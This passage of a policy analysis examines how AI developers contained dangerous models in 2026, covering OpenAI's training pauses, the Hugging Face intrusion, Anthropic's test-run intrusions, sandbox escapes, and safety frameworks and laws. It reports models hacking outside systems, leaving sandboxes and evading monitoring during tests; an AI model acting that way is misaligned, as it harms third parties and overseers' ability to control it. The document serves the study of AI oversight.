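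This is a substantial expense, and would probably count as a medium measure on Babcock and colleagues' scale, but it is not large enough to force a company out of a race. In Gan's economic model, computing power doubles every six months. At that rate a company gains another 20 per cent in about seven weeks, so even if monitoring added a fifth to the cost of all its work, the company would be only that far behind where it could have been, and the gap would not grow.

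The 20 per cent figure excludes the engineering work and the delays, which OpenAI called a "great cost" but did not quantify. Forlini reported that experts put the cost of the computing power used to investigate the hack at between $4 million and $15 million. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, and the lost weeks of training were very likely worth more.

#### The release of Astra

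OpenAI did not hold Astra back for long. On 1 September, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that a broad release was coming soon and that only a limited group of testers would have the model's full power. OpenAI began the rollout within days. Astra was the first model OpenAI had rated critical for cybersecurity, according to Fortune (2026), and customers had it about four weeks after the company first thought the model might qualify.

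The release resembles the middle course OpenAI had recommended, since the company limited an ability and sold the rest of the model. Anthropic had at first withheld all of Mythos from the public. Limiting an ability costs the developer much less than withholding the whole model and is more useful to customers, but it works only if the safeguards that block the ability are hard to bypass. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI. He thought OpenAI's new measures, if carried out well, were "probably enough to prevent the current generation of agents from causing harm", and said the key question was how the company would keep pace as its models became more capable.

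### The September pause

OpenAI paused again on 25 September, halting training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents did things nobody had asked them to do while searching US government websites. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reported that the company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place. OpenAI expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

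This pause lasted four weeks and seems to have gone further than the August one. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it was resuming both reinforcement learning and the internal use of its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Giving up its own best tools for a month is a real sacrifice for a company, but the rest of OpenAI's business carried on, and it held its annual developer conference four days after the pause began.

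When training resumed, OpenAI barred internet access while training its most advanced models. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes building an offline environment for this work and using the company's strongest models to attack the new barriers and look for weaknesses. This environment is much more restricted than the unprotected systems that Sotala described in 2016. At least for the training stage, one of the largest developers had adopted something close to boxing.

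The second pause shows that OpenAI had resumed training in August without knowing everything its agents had done. CTech, citing Reuters, reported that the company and outside experts were working through records from earlier in the year to reconstruct events. Altman admitted in September that the review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The pause does not prove that the August measures had failed, because the incidents dated from the summer and some or all of them may have happened before those measures took effect.

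In August, OpenAI could have waited until the review was complete. It might reply that the review had no obvious end, because investigators kept finding more cases, and that it had already fixed the weaknesses it knew about. That is a reasonable answer when systems can do only limited damage, but with a more dangerous system, an unfinished review would be a strong reason to keep waiting.

### Anthropic's review of its own tests

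On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests earlier in the year. It found the intrusions by reviewing its test runs with Irregular, a security company. PBS reported that two of the organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also described the intrusions as undetected at the time.

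Anthropic deserves some credit for looking and for telling the public what it found, since nobody else seems to have been about to expose it. But the timing suggests that it looked because of what had happened at OpenAI. If so, it could have done the review months earlier. In the spring, Anthropic had been careful about which outsiders could use Mythos, but at some point in the same year, models in its own tests were entering other companies' systems without anyone noticing.

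In the Anthropic case and a similar one at Meta, the model had internet access because someone had given it that access, deliberately or by mistake, according to ABC News. Among these early disclosures, only OpenAI's models got out of a closed test. Anthropic's incidents therefore show less about models' ability to escape, since a model that can already reach the internet has no barrier to get past. They are more troubling than OpenAI's as evidence about developers' choices.

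Outside testers soon found more cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates leading models, had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers had given the institute both models to test for dangers, and the testing itself became dangerous, as Babcock and colleagues had warned in 2016.

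Anthropic at first reached a different conclusion from OpenAI. In mid-August it said that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026). But by 1 September it had temporarily paused some training, according to *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026). The company later said that it had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security work. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which gave them reasons both to keep releasing models and to avoid another embarrassing accident.

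### Tens of thousands of incidents

The public cases are a small part of what the companies were looking into. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which leading models had done something an outside evaluator would consider a problem. Unnamed sources told her that the models had bypassed safeguards, left sandboxes or tried to avoid monitoring, some in tests and some in the real world. The total could still grow a lot.

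The number may be less alarming than it sounds. It includes failed attempts, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. In some of the tests, researchers were trying to provoke the models to misbehave. Companies also carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to Mills's sources. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to leave its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs of one experiment. At that rate, a company would record 10,000 attempts in about 670,000 runs. The 1.5 per cent comes from tasks that the model could not complete without leaving the sandbox, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

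More importantly for the question of containment, the companies kept running such tests at this scale while they were still counting what had gone wrong in earlier ones. OpenAI replied to the report by pointing to its new pause, and said it had stopped to add safeguards before and would probably do so again. Anthropic had commissioned an outside safety organisation to examine how its models behaved.

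People inside the companies disagreed about what to expect. Some at OpenAI regarded the Hugging Face incident as a one-off caused by an unusual test on an unreleased model, and thought better controls would make later incidents less severe. Other executives and researchers had limited confidence that any company could prevent all such behaviour, because a persistent model may get round a barrier in a way no person had thought of. In terms of the decision rule, the first group believes containment removes a large share of the risk, while the second believes that share is shrinking as models improve.

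### Models that may stay inside

By November the debate had shifted to whether some models should ever be released. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had proved difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

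One proposal was to keep future models of this kind for internal use only, so that outsiders would benefit from products and scientific results but couldn't use the models directly. Anthropic was already doing something like this when one of its mathematicians, with help from an unreleased research version of Claude, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years.

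As in the Heron example, keeping a model inside the company guards against criminals but does little about misalignment. The danger may grow if the company stops preparing the model for customers and so gives it more access. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The company said that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even when it was costly. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

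A developer would also give up less under an internal-only policy than it might seem. It would lose sales of its best model, but it could still use the model to write software, do research and build the next one, and competitors would learn less about it. Stopping training would mean giving up all of those benefits. If the choice is between the two, commercial pressure favours keeping the model and using it internally.

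Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Marks had said in September that senior people were the more worried ones. Both accounts are impressions, and they may describe different companies or different executives. Both could also be true of the same executives, since a leader may worry a lot about AI in general without knowing what the latest tests of a particular model showed.

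If the reports about these models are correct, a better sandbox may no longer solve the problem. Developers would then have to choose between using the model anyway, switching it off, and not training its successor. None of the 2026 decisions described so far required a company to permanently give up training a successor.

### Meta and the other developers

In August, Meta disclosed its one publicly known case, in which a model it was developing had used the internet to hack into another organisation's system. The contractor, an independent testing company, had set up the test incorrectly, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Meta may have intended to keep the model isolated. But a developer that hands its model to a contractor also depends on the contractor's care, and carelessness by any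 company involved in a test can undo the isolation.

Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese developers are harder to judge by the same standard. Hassabis and Musk endorsed a slower pace in September, and DeepSeek set conditions for publishing its weights in December. These statements and rules are weaker evidence than a decision to stop work on a particular model. Nearly all of the detailed evidence about such decisions comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because they have disclosed more of their failures. A company that reviews its records and publishes what it finds will look more careless than one that never checks, so these cases don't show that the other developers are safer.

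### Two readings

Developers' decisions in 2026 offer a good deal of support for the view that they will contain dangerous systems. Anthropic withheld Mythos because of its abilities. OpenAI isolated its July test in advance, slowed Astra on preliminary evidence, and paused training twice without any promise from its rivals. It also gave up internal use of its best models for a time and took on monitoring that costs a fifth as much as the work it covers. Earlier, OpenAI had limited internal use of its long-running model, and it credits those limits with allowing it to catch the problems. These examples contradict the view that competition makes any voluntary restraint impossible.

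The other reading is that developers tighten containment mainly after something goes wrong, then soon resume their work. OpenAI extended its monitoring after the July breach. Anthropic searched its old test runs after OpenAI announced a breach. OpenAI barred internet access during its most advanced training only in October, after a second set of disclosures and more than three months after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks and four weeks, and Astra reached customers within about a month of the warning about its abilities.

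Timing alone is weak evidence of carelessness. A two-week pause is the right length if a company needs two weeks to repair a fault, and building an offline training environment may have taken until October. The public record also overrepresents failures, because tests in which nothing escapes do not make the news, and the companies must have run a very large number of them. Some precautions that look late may have been added to earlier ones that worked well enough for weaker models.

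More worryingly, the companies decided for themselves when they had done enough. OpenAI set the condition for ending the September pause, judged whether it had met that condition and announced the result. An honest company could do this well, but it would be making the judgement while its most valuable project was paused.

The companies acted early when the danger was that outsiders would misuse a model, as with Mythos and the full version of Astra. They mostly acted late when the danger was what a model might do during their own training and tests. This is probably because a company can measure hacking ability before release but often discovers unwanted behaviour only when it happens, and because limits on training slow the company's own research, while limits on customers don't. Astra is a partial exception. OpenAI restricted internal work with it before the model was known to have harmed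 anyone, but a month after other models had broken into Hugging Face.

The sacrifices were real but moderate. In Gan's calibration, falling six weeks behind two equal rivals would lower a company's chance of winning from 33.3 per cent to about 31.1. If the prize were the $400 billion market of the earlier example, those 2.2 percentage points would be worth about $9 billion. A company that gives up that much for safety cares about it at least somewhat. OpenAI's pauses covered only part of its work, however, so they probably cost it less than that. A system that its developer could not make safe might have to stay contained for years, and by December 2026 no company had accepted a loss as large as that would bring.

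| Decision | What the developer limited | What prompted it | Known cost | How long it lasted | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-2 (2019) | Publication of the full model | Fear of misuse | Later publication | About nine months | Before |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos (April 2026) | Access for all but a small group of companies | The model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws | Lost sales | About two months until a safer version | Before any known misuse |
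| OpenAI, test of hacking ability (July 2026) | Network access, though with filters off and refusals reduced | The danger of the test itself | Effort of building the sandbox | Until the models got out | Before |
| OpenAI, response to the breach (July 2026) | Code execution in research clusters; all use of the prototype | The Hugging Face intrusion | Slower research; $4–15 million in computing power for the investigation | Limited code execution returned fairly quickly | After |
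| OpenAI, Astra (August 2026) | Internal testing, then full hacking abilities at release | Preliminary evidence of a critical level of ability | Delays to research | About four weeks until broad release | Before known harm by Astra, but after the July breach |
| OpenAI, first training pause (August 2026) | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The July breach and the evidence about Astra | Delay; new monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference it covers | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | After |
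| Anthropic, review and training pause (July–August 2026) | Some training | Followed the discovery of three intrusions | Delay | Temporary | After |
| OpenAI, second training pause (September 2026) | Training and internal use of its most advanced models | Incidents involving government websites and other services | Delay; construction of an offline training environment | Four weeks | After |

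## Promises and laws that bear on the choice

OpenAI decided for itself when to end its second training pause, which began in September 2026. A promise or a law can limit that freedom. How much it limits the developer depends on whether it covers internal use as well as release, who judges compliance, what happens after a violation, and whether the developer can change the rule on its own.

### The companies' safety frameworks

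Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and by December 2026 it was in its ninth version. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy voluntary. The policy covers internal use in some detail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes the review a model goes through before staff may use it and the monitoring afterwards. Anthropic judged that a misaligned model was more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use than through customers' use. The report also covers Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers were already using Model 2 heavily to write software and automate engineering, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

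Anthropic does most of the judging itself. In February 2026, for example, it set itself the goal of building a system that could match all the outsiders it rewards for finding ways round its filters against biological and chemical weapons. In October it compared the two, announced that it had met the goal nearly three months early, and archived the goal (Anthropic, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). That goal had a clear test, but dangerous abilities are harder to measure. Also in February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

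Outsiders have gained some influence. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, has had the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Anthropic also let METR examine how far AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's overall conclusions about the risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement without seeing much of its basis, so competition limits outside checking too.

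Anthropic's policy has no penalty for a breach. In 2024 the company reported several lapses, including a set of tests that it finished three days after its three-month deadline. It considered the risk minimal, and the next version of the policy allowed six months. A deadline is a weak constraint if the developer can extend it after missing it. Still, Anthropic published its lapses rather than hiding them, and the longer interval may well produce better tests, as it argued.

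OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two main levels. A model with "High" ability in an area such as hacking needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" ability also needs them during development. The framework therefore limits internal work mainly at the Critical level, which is why OpenAI halted some work on Astra in August 2026. An internal group of experts advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and it must disclose the change publicly.

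The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework extends the company's safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach a certain level of skill at AI research. The company runs these reviews itself and, like the other two companies, can change its framework without outside approval.

According to AInauten's *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki thinks commitments like the Preparedness Framework should become mandatory, with auditors, government agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

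### Anthropic's decision to stop promising a pause

Early versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set precautions for each level of AI ability. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses.

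Anthropic's main reason for narrowing its pledge was competition. It had hoped the industry would come to agree about the risks, but that had not happened. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Firstpost reported that the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a separate chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

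The argument is reasonable, and it resembles the reasoning of the teams in the 2013 race model. If a pause by Anthropic would only let a less careful company take the lead, keeping the promise could make everyone less safe. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the promise. A promise to pause barely constrains a company until its models are nearly dangerous enough to require one, so a developer that withdraws the promise as its models approach that point gives outsiders little reason to rely on its next one.

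The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the matter closely believed Anthropic had broken its commitments. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

The dispute resumed on 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision, and that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Among the signers were the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker, who had argued in 2018 that engineers would test their machines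 before trusting them. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably did not all object to the same thing.

Anthropic continued to show restraint after dropping its promise, and this is the best reply to its critics. In an April 2026 revision, it made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and it paused some training that summer. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next year, and it can infer almost nothing about that from the company's freedom to pause. An employee who wants to stop a launch is also in a weaker position without a written commitment to point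 to.

### Voluntary agreements with the White House

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 lets developers submit their most advanced models to the government for up to 30 days of testing before public release. An earlier proposal would have required access 90 days before release, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. Trump had refused to sign an earlier text in May because he feared it could endanger America's lead over China. O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* that the director of the National Security Agency would lead decisions about which models qualify. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that so much discretion could let the government punish companies it was quarrelling with, such as Anthropic.

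In August, officials met the companies to settle the details of a testing framework. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the framework, and *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that the threshold at which a model qualifies is classified. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a company has withheld a model it should have submitted.

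The order has little to do with containing a misaligned system. The 30 days come before public release, when the developer's own staff may have been using the model for months. Developers can also decline to take part. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, called the order a step in the right direction but told CGTN (2026) that the government needed the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk". The government did force Anthropic to suspend Fable that same month, so developers could not assume that the government would rely only on voluntary testing.

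The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia went further on 29 September, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks of companies that train and deploy leading models:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
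2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord covers training, which the June order does not, and it adds an outside auditor for companies that had been checking only themselves. But the auditor reports to the company's own board, and none of the four layers specifies when a company should stop. The Accord also creates no legal duties and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

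The events of that day gave some reason to doubt that they would. During OpenAI's developer conference, *The New York Times* reported that the company's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models first broke into other organisations' computers. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Its signatories acknowledged that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. In Gan's model, the Accord would not slow the race at all.

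### Laws in force

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American law that deals most directly with internal use. It applies to developers of models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review their precautions before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company, and regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use.

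SB 53 makes companies' voluntary promises partly enforceable. If a company breaks its own published framework, the state's attorney general can go to court to seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The company can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also does not specify how strict a framework has to be, so a company could comply by promising very little about containment and keeping that promise.

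The fine is also much smaller than the cost of serious containment. In the first example of the decision rule, containment cost $2 billion, which is 2,000 times the maximum fine. Bad publicity and the chance of a lawsuit probably matter more to a large company than the fine.

Two of the law's definitions leave gaps. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer to escape monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, unless the model does it in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it may not have qualified. A fixed computing threshold can also miss the models the law was meant to cover, because better methods let a company reach the same ability with less computing power.

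New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Paypers reported in November that the fine for a first violation can reach $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028. Those audits will partly address the weakness of self-assessment, but much could happen in the year before they start.

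The European Union's AI Act has much larger penalties. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model has to test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, close to the $2 billion that containment cost in the example. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which nobody has the power to do under the California law.

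The Act is weaker on internal use, because it regulates models that a company places on the European market and exempts research and testing before then. A model that a company in San Francisco uses only for its own research may therefore fall outside most of these duties.

| Promise or law | Covers internal use? | Who judges compliance? | What follows a breach? | Can the developer change it alone? |
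|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Yes | Anthropic, with some outside review | No penalty in the policy | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework | Mainly at the "Critical" level | OpenAI's leaders and board | No penalty in the framework | Yes |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Large-scale use of some models | Google | No penalty in the framework | Yes |
| Executive order of June 2026 | No | Government testers, if the developer takes part | Nothing | It can decline to take part |
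| White House Accord | Yes, in training and deployment | Internal teams, an outside auditor and the board | Nothing | It can stop complying |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | The state's attorney general and the courts | Up to $1 million per violation | Not the law, but its own framework |
| EU AI Act | Only in part | The European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of revenue; withdrawal of the model | No |

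### Bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed several stronger rules, but none had become law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

The proposals differ in how much of the choice they would take from developers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow, although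 most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

A fourth bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. Developers would not have to decide whether to contain a dangerous new system, because the bill would stop them from training one.

Democrats, who wrote most of these proposals, take control of both houses in January 2027, but any bill would still need Trump's signature. His White House has proposed overriding state AI laws without creating a new regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), though this has not been enacted either. Depending on its wording, such a law could remove California's rules on internal use without replacing them. Amodei argues instead for a federal minimum that states may exceed and that leaves companies liable for harm, according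 to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Proposals for common limits

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, was the first of several proposals from the companies for slowing down together. Under its plan, each company would first admit outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, since competitors who agree to hold back products can break competition law.

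The evaluators matter because a company that slows down needs to know whether its rivals have done the same. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises them access similar to what the company's internal risk teams have. They would verify safety practices and report incidents, which is more than an auditor can do on an occasional visit. However, the plan does not give them the power to stop a training run.

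In November, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for laws covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, the overall pace of development and a speed limit on AI that improves AI. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build better ones. This restriction on internal use is a form of containment because it keeps a new system out of the work where misalignment could do the most lasting damage. Citing Reuters, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Amodei wanted the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks.

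The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost too short to discuss. He had compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a sensible driver would stop instead of slowing down a little. He supposed that an extremely capable system might arrive only six model generations after rapid self-improvement begins. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, within the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

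Pachocki proposed a limit on ability instead of time. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that companies should compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Text comes to a model in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gave the correct token a probability pᵢ at each of N places, its loss is

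loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower numbers mean better prediction. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, though he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers agree not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would define in advance the milestone required to cross it, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. To start the process, he published OpenAI's figures, even though competitors can now see where the company stands.

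The measure has technical problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,400. If one divides the passage into 2,000 tokens and the other into 2,500, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56. If the limit were 0.70, the second model would seem to have crossed it, while the first had only reached it. Companies could avoid this by using the same text and dividing the total loss by its length instead of by the number of tokens.

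In December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), replied by publishing his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised loss as a research tool but warned that it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, which a complete system would need to offset. Loss also does not depend on reinforcement learning, where a model learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stop at the agreed loss and keep making its model more capable in this later stage of training, which OpenAI paused in August and September. This is a good reason to include Pachocki's "other measurements", and an agreement that left them vague would be easy to get round.

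### Why a developer might accept a rule that binds everyone

The leaders who wrote these proposals had not been willing to stop alone for long. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* quotes Pachocki as writing that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader interventions were required. This position can be consistent, even if it can look insincere, because a rule that binds every developer changes what each one gives up by containing its systems.

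In the earlier racing example, a four-month delay added $40 billion to the $2 billion cost of containment. Because a rival might cause the same disaster anyway, the company's leaders would not contain their system alone unless they put the chance of disaster above about 34 per cent. If a rule delays every company by four months, nobody falls behind, so the company avoids the $40 billion cost. Its revenue still arrives later, which costs it about $4 billion, given a one-in-three chance of winning the $400 billion market and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year. The total is then about $6 billion, and since the rule restrains the rivals' systems too, the threshold falls to roughly 2.5 per cent. A leader who put the chance of disaster at one in four would therefore refuse to act alone but vote for the rule.

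By the same arithmetic, a leader who puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent would still oppose a common rule, so a voluntary agreement may fail to attract the developers whose scepticism makes the others race. A law can bind developers without their consent, but only where it can be enforced, and no American law can stop a developer in China from training a model there.

Companies would also disagree about which rule to have. A fixed limit on ability holds back the leading company first and lets the others catch up while it waits. A compulsory waiting period delays everyone by about the same amount, so the leader keeps its lead. Leading companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer waiting periods, and their rivals to prefer a limit. The choice also affects safety. If several companies were level at the limit when regulators raised it, they would be in the most dangerous position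 in the 2013 model, where even a small cut in precautions is enough to take the lead.

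## Who would control the first advanced systems

Control over an AI system consists of three separate powers. The first is the power to run it, which means having the weights and computers and being able to give it tasks. The second is the power to set its limits, such as which networks it can reach and which requests it refuses. The third is the power to order those limits lifted, even if the people who set them object.

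One person could hold all three, but large organisations usually divide them. At the company that trained Heron, eight hundred engineers run the model, and a security team decides what it is allowed to access. The chief executive can tell that team to widen the model's access within days.

| Situation | Who runs the system | Who sets its limits | Who can order them lifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Customers, on the developer's computers | The developer | The developer's leaders |
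| Internal use | The developer's staff | A safety or security team | The chief executive or the board |
| Claude on military systems | The US Department of War | Anthropic, by contract | Disputed in 2026 |
| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Each user | Each user |
| Stolen weights | The thief | The thief | The thief, or a government behind the thief |
| Single national project | The project's staff | The project's managers | The government |

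Containment depends most on who can lift the limits, because a limit lasts only as long as that person wants to keep it. Governments can also impose limits against a developer's wishes, as the United States did when it made Anthropic suspend Fable.

### Who could be first

American companies are the most likely to build the first advanced system, partly because they have far more computing power than anyone else. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They used satellite images of the cooling units to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with figures on Huawei's chip sales. They estimated that the site's working chips were equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's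 Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power as the central estimate and about eight times as much as the top of the range.

China lacks chips more than it lacks data centres. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that the United States has 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, a little over twice as much as China, which has over 24. But Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), which names American export controls as the main constraint. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculated that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

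American policy could shrink this advantage. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese developers have also used smuggled Nvidia chips, rented chips in data centres outside China, and trained their models on the outputs of American models. Parekh writes that in November 2026 the US government and the American AI companies moved to block all three practices.

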